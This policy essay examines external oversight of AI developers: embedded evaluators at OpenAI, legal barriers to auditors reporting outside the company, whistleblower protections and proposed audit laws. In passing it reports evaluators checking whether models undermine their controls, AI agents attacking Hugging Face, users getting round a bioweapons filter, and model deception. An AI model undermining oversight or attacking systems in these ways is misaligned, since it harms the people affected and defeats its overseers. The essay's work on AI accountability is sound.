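- *Apollo Research* will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice.
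- *METR* will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own checks may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results. METR and OpenAI also intend to conduct a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- *Transluce*, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, starting in early December.
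- *Goodfire*, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably compares the work to contract work. The arrangement may well make the models safer, but it isn't independent oversight.

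OpenAI says the four organisations will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. Each organisation's access depends on its task. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it might look bad.

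Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

Transluce faces a more serious restriction: it can't publish results about any model that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Much of the case for embedding evaluators is that a model can be dangerous before its release, but the public won't see Transluce's results about models at that stage. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's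 directors will learn more than the public.

The rules also restrict Apollo's contact with employees. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

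These rules make it hard for a worried employee to approach Apollo in confidence, as a whistleblower can approach an IG.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

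Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Even an employee would know little about how the company worked if they could speak only to approved colleagues and never read their messages.

Others were harsher. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, said OpenAI controlled too much for the assessments to be truly independent. Both critics have conflicts with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main complaint.

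OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI is moving toward fulfilling its pledge or backing away from it.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, and he thinks it plausibly meets the White House Accord. But he notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord and left out Altman's pledge, which suggests that OpenAI is retreating to the weaker commitment.

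### How the terms compare with the Inspector General Act

| | IG of a Cabinet department | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | President, with the Senate's consent | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each embedded employee |
| Pay | Congress provides the money; OMB releases it | Nothing from AI companies | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
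| Access | All agency records, with some exceptions | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three categories off limits | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| Publication | IG must publish most reports | No approval needed | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Agency head can comment on reports to Congress but can't alter them | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can say if they affected its conclusions |
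| Termination | President, after notice and reasons to Congress | Continues only as long as both sides agree | Ends after six weeks unless both sides agree to more |

METR and Transluce have one advantage over an IG, which is that neither relies on the organisation it examines for income. An AI developer couldn't cut off METR's money as OMB cut off CIGIE's. But relying on donations may limit how many people METR can send to a developer.

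The evaluators' independence is weakest in how they are chosen and dismissed. A developer that dislikes a report can invite a different evaluator next time without explaining why to a legislature. Presidents have shown that it is easy to break the rule requiring them to notify Congress before removing an inspector general, but doing so at least gives Congress and the courts something to object to.

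An embedded evaluator is an outsider working inside the company with its permission, while an IG is part of the agency and has a legal duty to report problems outside it. If METR found a problem at Anthropic that would call for a seven-day letter from an IG, METR would be allowed to publish its finding but not required to warn a public authority by a deadline.

Schuett's internal auditors would have the opposite weakness. They would have a permanent place in the company and a clear duty to report, but only to the board.

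## What legal obstacles stop an AI developer's audit unit from reporting outside?

US law generally lets an AI developer share its auditors' findings with anyone it likes, because most of the secrets in them belong to the developer. If an auditor wants to report something the company would rather keep quiet, the law gives the auditor some protection for going to the government, but very little for going to a private evaluator or the public.

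Suppose an auditor at a Californian developer finds that a filter meant to stop a model from helping people make biological weapons failed for a tenth of users from March to May. The company's published safety report said the filter covered all users. The auditor's file contains users' conversations, a description of how the filter works, and a memo from the company's lawyers about the failure.

### What the auditor owes the company

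Most employees of AI developers sign confidentiality agreements. Even without an agreement, an employee owes the company a duty of loyalty, which includes keeping its secrets. The company may sue an auditor who breaches either obligation, as well as dismiss them. But because the auditor owes both obligations to the company, it can release the auditor from them.

Such agreements can be very restrictive. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That July, insiders complained that its agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports and later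 published its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

The audit profession's rules also discourage outside reporting. The Institute of Internal Auditors' current standards forbid auditors to disclose confidential information to unauthorised parties unless the auditors have a legal or professional responsibility to do so. A chief auditor who thinks managers have accepted too much risk must tell the board, but the standards provide no further step.

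The 2017 edition set more specific rules for releasing results outside the organisation. Unless the law required otherwise, the chief auditor first had to assess the risk to the organisation, consult senior management or lawyers as appropriate, and restrict how the recipient could use the results.

These standards aren't laws, and the word "unauthorised" gives a company wide discretion to allow outside reporting. If the board's audit charter names a regulator or an evaluator as a recipient, an auditor who reports to that recipient is following the standards.

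### Reporting to a government agency

A company can't always use a confidentiality agreement to stop an auditor from going to the government. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce such an agreement. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. The auditor in the example could rely on it if the company had told investors that the filter worked.

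The description of the filter is probably a trade secret. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), nobody is liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't expressly cover breach of contract claims, but courts are often reluctant to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime in good faith.

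The auditor must also suspect a *violation of law*, and a failed safeguard may not be one. Sayidali and colleagues point out that many of the most serious risks from advanced AI aren't yet illegal. The company's false published statement about the filter helps the auditor here, because California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company had published nothing about the filter, the auditor would have a weaker legal basis for reporting the same failure.

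The lawyers' memo is harder to share because attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so the auditor has no right to waive it. If the company shows the memo to an agency, most federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that it has waived the privilege for everyone, including people suing it. A promise of confidentiality from the agency usually doesn't prevent this. The Eighth Circuit has taken the opposite view on waiver since 1978, but few courts have followed it.

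Under a law Congress passed in 2006, a bank can give privileged documents to its supervisors and still claim privilege against anyone else. AI developers have no equivalent protection, which weakens Anthropic's comparison of its embedded evaluators to bank examiners.

Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. The auditor could tell an agency that the filter failed for a tenth of users without mentioning the memo. An audit unit would avoid much of this problem by keeping its findings separate from legal advice.

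The rules for classified material are stricter still. If the model also served an intelligence agency, the auditor could give classified details only to someone with the right clearance and a need to know them, and the company couldn't waive that rule. But employees of intelligence contractors can use the "urgent concern" procedure to take some complaints to the agency's IG and then to Congress.

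### Why companies fear a written finding

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he alleged that the company had tested models without adequate safeguards and had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with his office and had already published a detailed technical report. No court has yet tested the allegations.

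In a case like this, an internal report that had warned of the danger could be the company's most damaging document. Routine audit reports usually aren't privileged, because a company would write them whether or not it needed legal advice. Hiring the auditors through a law firm doesn't always protect their reports. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway.

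A developer that fears lawsuits might involve lawyers in every sensitive audit or discourage auditors from writing things down. Either would make outside reporting worse. But keeping a routine report inside the company doesn't protect it from a court order, so the fear of lawsuits is a weaker argument against outside reporting than it seems.

### Reporting to a private evaluator

An auditor can tell an evaluator most things if the company agrees. Information remains a trade secret as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, such as making the evaluator sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR, except in categories it keeps off limits, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times.

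The evaluator then has to keep the secret too. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one contract seen by Reuters can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Redaction terms can soften such a ban, but the developer has to agree to them.

Without the company's agreement, the auditor is in a much worse position, because the trade secret immunity covers disclosures to officials and lawyers, and an evaluator such as METR is neither. The statute also covers disclosures made to an official "indirectly", so the auditor could argue that the evaluator was only a go-between, but relying on that argument would be risky.

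Other rules apply even when the company consents:

- *Privilege.* Showing the lawyers' memo to an evaluator would probably waive attorney-client privilege. A separate protection for documents prepared for a lawsuit is more likely to survive if the evaluator keeps them confidential and isn't an opponent in the case.
- *Selective disclosure.* Regulation FD, an SEC rule, stops listed companies from giving important unpublished information to certain investors and market professionals before everyone else. It doesn't prevent a company from informing an evaluator who has agreed to keep the information confidential. It would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic only once they became public companies.
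- *Export controls.* Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can count as an export and require a licence. The government briefly controlled two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted those controls around the end of June 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- *Personal data.* Users' conversations may contain health details or names. Under the EU's data protection law, the company needs a legal basis to share them, so the auditor should normally remove identifying details or report only totals.

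These rules mainly restrict the evidence the auditor can disclose. None of them would prevent the auditor from reporting, with the company's consent, that the filter failed for a tenth of users.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Permission to talk to an evaluator may not protect an employee if the company is vague about what that permission covers. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluator (AFP, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, The Standard). They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

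OpenAI suspected a leak about the design of its models. According to Hindustan Times, Balesni said that OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help analyse records of the incident. He denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

All three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him only that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from it first.

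Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI's leaders also objected to their use of disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI said it hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, but that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman said OpenAI didn't object to the access itself, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear.

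On 9 October OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Korbak thinks it did, since he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking.

OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. If the researchers revealed model designs to Greenblatt, the trade secret immunity wouldn't protect them. Even if they didn't, they might have little legal recourse, because California employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason. SB 53 could protect Korbak's internal warnings if they met its conditions and contributed to his dismissal, but it doesn't protect conversations with METR.

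Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. OpenAI could do this with little effort by listing which subjects each employee may discuss, with whom, and on which app. The list would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff.

### Telling the public

Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so a company has a strong claim against an employee who posts one online. The federal immunity covers documents filed in court under seal, but not a blog post or a conversation with a journalist.

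The auditor may also have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing resources and training. In the example, explaining how users got past the filter could be dangerous until the company repairs it. Announcing after the repair that the filter had failed for a tenth of users would reveal very little.

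The EU's whistleblower directive offers more protection for going public than US law does, so an employee in Dublin might have protection that the auditor in California lacks. The directive protects workers who go public after reporting to the authorities and getting no appropriate action, normally within three months. It also protects those who go straight to the public if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

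### Does whistleblower law protect someone whose job is to find problems?

Whistleblower laws are usually written for employees who happen to discover wrongdoing, but an internal auditor is paid to look for it. Some US courts, interpreting other employment laws, have refused to protect people who reported a problem merely as part of their job. The laws most relevant to AI developers treat auditors differently.

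**SB 53** suits a safety auditor well because it protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's rules for AI companies or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for such a risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). But reports that the developer has broken the rules don't have to meet that threshold, and the false statement about the filter fits this ground.

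SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety risks, which may not include an auditor who checks only the company's governance. It doesn't cover an outside audit firm's staff, because they aren't the developer's employees. California's general whistleblower law covers reports that are part of an employee's normal duties, but only if the employee suspects a violation of law. It also lets employers act against staff who reveal trade secrets or privileged communications.

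The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would replace state safety laws for the most capable models, including California's SB 53, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If it passed without whistleblower rules of its own, auditors could have less protection than they do now.

**The SEC's whistleblower programme** pays people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, usually 10% to 30% of the money collected. Internal auditors normally can't claim an award for what they learn at work, because finding problems is already their job. One exception lets them qualify once 120 days have passed since they reported the information to the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or a supervisor. An auditor who reports internally on 1 March could therefore qualify by going to the SEC on or after 29 June.

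Two other exceptions let an auditor qualify without waiting, if there is good reason to think that the company will obstruct an investigation or that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. A danger to the public doesn't count unless it also threatens that kind of financial harm.

The 120-day wait affects only eligibility for an award, and an auditor may report to the SEC on the first day. Waiting can be dangerous, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC before the company retaliates. Another federal law protects people who report internally at listed companies, but generally not at private ones. An auditor at a private developer who tells only the board, then waits 120 days to qualify for an award, has no Dodd-Frank protection during the wait. The company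 might also release another major model in that time.

Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code protects federal contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law related to a federal contract, to an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office or Congress. An auditor at a developer with a civilian government contract may therefore be able to take a serious finding to a federal inspector general. A similar law covers defence contractors' employees, but neither law covers work for intelligence agencies.

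The EU directive protects people who learn of breaches through their work, and it doesn't exclude auditors. It covers only certain areas of EU law, which now include the AI Act, so an auditor would have to connect the failed filter to a breach in one of those areas. An auditor employed in California would probably fall outside the national laws that implement the directive.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close the largest gap in federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. They could report to regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement or Congress, and the clause protecting those reports has no exception for auditors.

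But the bill would not protect a report to METR, and it isn't yet law. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless this Congress passes it, the bill will lapse when the next Congress meets in January 2027, though its supporters could reintroduce it.

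### Which obstacles can the company remove?

| Obstacle | What the company can do | What only the law can change |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements and loyalty | Name outside recipients in contracts and the audit charter | Protect auditors who report without permission |
| Trade secrets | Share them under a confidentiality agreement | Extend the immunity to approved private evaluators |
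| Attorney-client privilege | Keep facts separate from legal advice, or waive the privilege | Let regulators see privileged documents without a general waiver |
| Selective disclosure | Make recipients promise confidentiality | Little needs to change |
| Personal data | Remove identifying details or get users' consent | Authorise access to the rest |
| Export controls | Apply for a licence or use eligible staff | Exempt approved evaluators |
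| Classified material | Use recipients with the right clearance | Change who may receive it |
| Use in lawsuits | Little, for routine audit reports | Limit how courts may use audit papers |

A developer that wanted its auditors to report outside could remove most of the everyday obstacles with a contract and a new audit charter. But it could also withdraw its permission just when a finding became embarrassing. It could give up some of that freedom by agreeing with the outside body on a contract it couldn't cancel alone. Without such a contract, an auditor would still need a statute.

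## Should an AI developer's audit unit report to an outside body?

Under this proposal, a developer's auditors would remain its employees but would have a standing duty to report certain serious findings to a named outside body, even if managers objected. The company would also have to notify that body, with reasons, before dismissing the head of the audit unit. None of the US laws described below requires either step; they rely on outside auditors or on reports from the company.

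A duty to report to an outside body seems worth adopting for a small class of findings. The case for it is weaker where an outside verifier already has continuous access to the company.

### Why the board may not be enough

Directors get most of their information about a company from its managers. An audit unit that reports to the board gives directors a second source, but this helps only if they act on what they learn. They may have little financial reason to, because the worst harms from an AI model would mostly fall on people outside the company.

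Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that the largest harms could cost far more than an AI company is worth, and that damages it can't pay don't deter it. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that size, the expected harm is $160 billion. The company can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the risk would therefore be a bad investment for shareholders, even though it would prevent $160 billion in expected harm.

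Customers won't necessarily demand the safeguard either, since a rogue model might attack a company that never bought the model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects. That duty allows directors to spend the $20 billion, but the people affected can't force them to do so.

Outside reviewers can't fully replace the audit unit, because they see less. Brundage (2026), who founded the auditing institute AVERI, writes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. An August article in Fortune (2026) argues that most expertise on the safety of the leading models is inside the companies that build them, and that it should move outside over time. Until then, a developer's own staff are most likely to notice a failed safeguard.

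### A state agency

Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's audit rule, which covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The state therefore receives the report through the company it concerns, much as Congress receives an inspector general's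 seven-day letter through the agency head.

The audit may also be narrow. Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the Act, but DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that limits the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks, which are the safety plans developers must publish. On that reading, a developer with an undemanding plan could pass by following that plan.

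Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

SB 315 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees and summarise the disclosures for officers and directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's hotline. But calling the hotline is a choice that an auditor may have to defend to colleagues, and reporting outside the company would be much easier to defend if it were a duty.

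### A federal agency

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give oversight of AI developers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

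Its strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the developer adequately controls catastrophic risks. At least every six months, the verifier would have to send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which avoids the main flaw in the seven-day letter, that it reaches Congress only through the agency head.

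Bad news would travel faster:

1. If a verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell both the Under Secretary and the developer.
2. The developer has seven days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
3. The developer must send its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report.
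4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days unless renewed, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer that broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day. No IG's finding carries that kind of force. But the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and make the final decision on emergency orders, so an administration that wanted faster AI development could ignore a verifier's warning.

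The bill does not require a developer's own auditors to report to an outside body. A verifier could request their reports, because it would have a right to unredacted records, but it would have to know what to ask for.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit rules, and Trahan's office names SB 315 as one of the laws it targets. If Congress passed the bill soon, the first Illinois audit might never happen. Industry critics had already objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

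### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for a large developer is a far greater threat than anything in SB 315.

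These duties fall on the company, not its auditors. A developer could tell its audit unit to send serious findings to the AI Office as well, but a US company may hesitate to give a foreign regulator more information than it gives its own government. Export controls could also restrict the sharing of technical details.

### A licensed private verifier

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on private AI auditors. Neither law requires the auditors to tell the state what they find at a developer.

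The first law, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to hire one, but those that do may pay market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organization must report to the state every year on its methods and funding. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive.

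The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it or retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. Auditors give their report to the company.

Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, objects to arrangements in which developers choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers want repeat business and can win more of it by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would need enough expertise to check their technical judgements, and with that expertise it would have much less need for private verifiers.

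Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, so it would have reason to inspect carefully. He concedes that this doesn't work for the most extreme catastrophes, because no insurer could pay for them.

His criticism of developers' power to choose is convincing, and the experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors supports it. The FRONTIER Act would make the problem worse in one respect, by giving licensed verifiers immunity from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Developers disagree about who should choose. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI's would let developers hire their own auditor. Fathom campaigns for the verifier model, so it has a stake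 in the comparison.

Weil's objection applies even more strongly to an internal audit unit, because all its staff depend on the developer for their salaries. Nobody should treat the unit's approval as proof that a model is safe. Its reports of failures deserve more trust, since an employee has little to gain by inventing a failure that embarrasses the employer. The unit should therefore have a duty to report failures to an outside body, but assurances of safety should come from someone else.

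Insurers could receive these findings too. In January, Fortune (2026) reported Brundage's view that insurers or investors might push developers to hire independent auditors. An insurer could also require the internal unit to report to it promptly as a condition of cover.

### The public

Illinois will require developers to put redacted audit reports on their websites. But SB 315 exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law, so the public may be unable to get the redacted parts from the government.

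Publishing audit findings can embarrass a company but can't force it to fix anything, and some details would help attackers. An audit unit could safely publish a few numbers each quarter, such as how many serious findings it made and how many remained unfixed after their deadline. Outsiders would then notice if the findings suddenly stopped.

### Objections

Employees may stop confiding in auditors if what they say could reach a prosecutor. The unit can reduce that fear by reporting what failed without naming the person who described it. Some engineers will still say less, which is a good reason to send only a few kinds of finding to the outside body.

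Each additional recipient could leak secrets. But a finding need not contain many secrets, and a recipient who needs the evidence can read it at the developer's office. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require on-site reading for compliance audits and restrict copying and note-taking.

An audit unit that reports to both the developer and an outside body may also lose the trust of the developer's managers, who could treat it as an informer and stop asking for its advice. Inspectors general have the same problem. Sending most audits only to the board reduces it.

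The outside audits that Illinois mandates won't make the duty redundant, though other mandatory audits might. Suppose an outside auditor delivers a report on 31 January 2028 and a safeguard fails the next day. The next report could arrive on 31 January 2029, and the developer would then have 30 days to pass it on. The state might not learn of the failure for 13 months, even if the audit unit noticed it within a week.

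Incident reports wouldn't necessarily fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act, for example, defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or certain kinds of deception by the model. A filter that failed without causing such harm wouldn't count.

Illinois may also struggle to find auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The August Fortune article is more optimistic and says that organisations such as METR and the big audit firms have much of the necessary expertise. Both may be right, because people who can test a model may never have audited a company.

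The redundancy objection is much stronger under the FRONTIER Act. A verifier with continuous access and a seven-day deadline would serve most of the internal duty's purpose. The audit unit could tell the verifier where to look, and would need its own channel to the government only if the verifier ignored it.

### What can a company bind itself to?

The Supreme Court's limits on protecting officials from removal don't apply to private companies, but corporate and employment law impose other limits. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the board in charge unless the company's charter provides otherwise. A majority of directors can usually reverse a policy that an earlier majority adopted. The head of an audit unit is also usually an at-will employee, whom the company can dismiss without giving a reason.

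The company could promise in an employment contract to dismiss the head of the audit unit only for cause. If it broke the promise, a court would normally award money rather than reinstate the head.

A supermajority rule is harder to evade. If dismissing the audit unit's head takes two-thirds of a seven-member board, or five votes, three directors can block it. But if the rule is only a board policy, four directors can repeal it and then dismiss the head. A rule in the charter is safer, because repealing it takes the same two-thirds vote and shareholders' approval. Even then, whoever controls the election of directors can eventually replace the three who object.

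The company could also write the reporting duty into its charter. Shareholders would have to approve any change to the duty, but people outside the company usually couldn't sue to enforce it.

A contract with the outside body solves that problem by giving an outsider the right to sue. Courts normally award damages for a breach, but an evaluator that never receives a finding has almost no financial loss to claim. The contract should therefore expressly let the evaluator seek a court order to obtain the finding.

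The contract should also require notice of a dismissal, but not give the outside body a veto over it. A Delaware court might decide that a veto gives away too much of the board's authority. In 2024 Delaware expressly allowed companies to make such contracts with shareholders, but a regulator or evaluator usually isn't a shareholder. A promise to wait 30 days before a dismissal and explain the reasons leaves the decision with the board.

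The company could usefully agree in advance that a dismissed head of the audit unit may discuss the unit's findings with the outside body for 90 days. It would then have much less reason to dismiss the head to keep a finding secret, and the clause might never need to be enforced in court.

### A worked design

A Californian developer could adopt the following rules now, using its charter and a contract with an evaluator:

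| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The unit finds that a safeguard against catastrophic harm doesn't work as the company has claimed, or that managers have obstructed an audit. The head of the unit decides alone. |
| Clock | The unit reports within seven days of the finding, or 72 hours if the danger is imminent. Managers can add comments a week later. |
| Recipient | The board, California's Attorney General and an evaluator such as METR all receive the report at the same time. |
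| Redaction | The company can remove security details, personal data and instructions for defeating the safeguard, but not the date or scale of the failure. The evaluator can read the full version on site and dispute redactions publicly. |
| Pay | Independent directors set a three-year budget. The head gets a salary but no shares or bonus, and the evaluator takes no money from the company. |
| Removal | Two-thirds of directors must agree, after 30 days' notice to both outside recipients with specific reasons. The company can cut off the head's access immediately over a suspected leak, but must tell them the same day. |

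The Attorney General can take legal action but may not understand the technical evidence, while the evaluator can judge the evidence but can't compel anyone. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Under Secretary could take the Attorney General's place, and a licensed verifier could take the evaluator's.

In the earlier example of the failed biological-weapons filter, if the unit confirmed the failure on 1 June, all three recipients would know by 8 June. The Attorney General could ask why the company's safety report was wrong, and the evaluator could check whether the repair worked.

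The trigger is the easiest part to defeat. A company could make its public claims so vague that no failure contradicts them. Managers could also press the board to appoint a loyal head, who would leave awkward subjects out of the audit plan. The seven-day period would then never start for those subjects, because it begins only when the unit makes a finding. The evaluator could suggest subjects and publish any refusal, but only for subjects it already knows about.

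Many assessors are also small and at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press. An evaluator that refuses the developer's money needs donors or a pooled fund.

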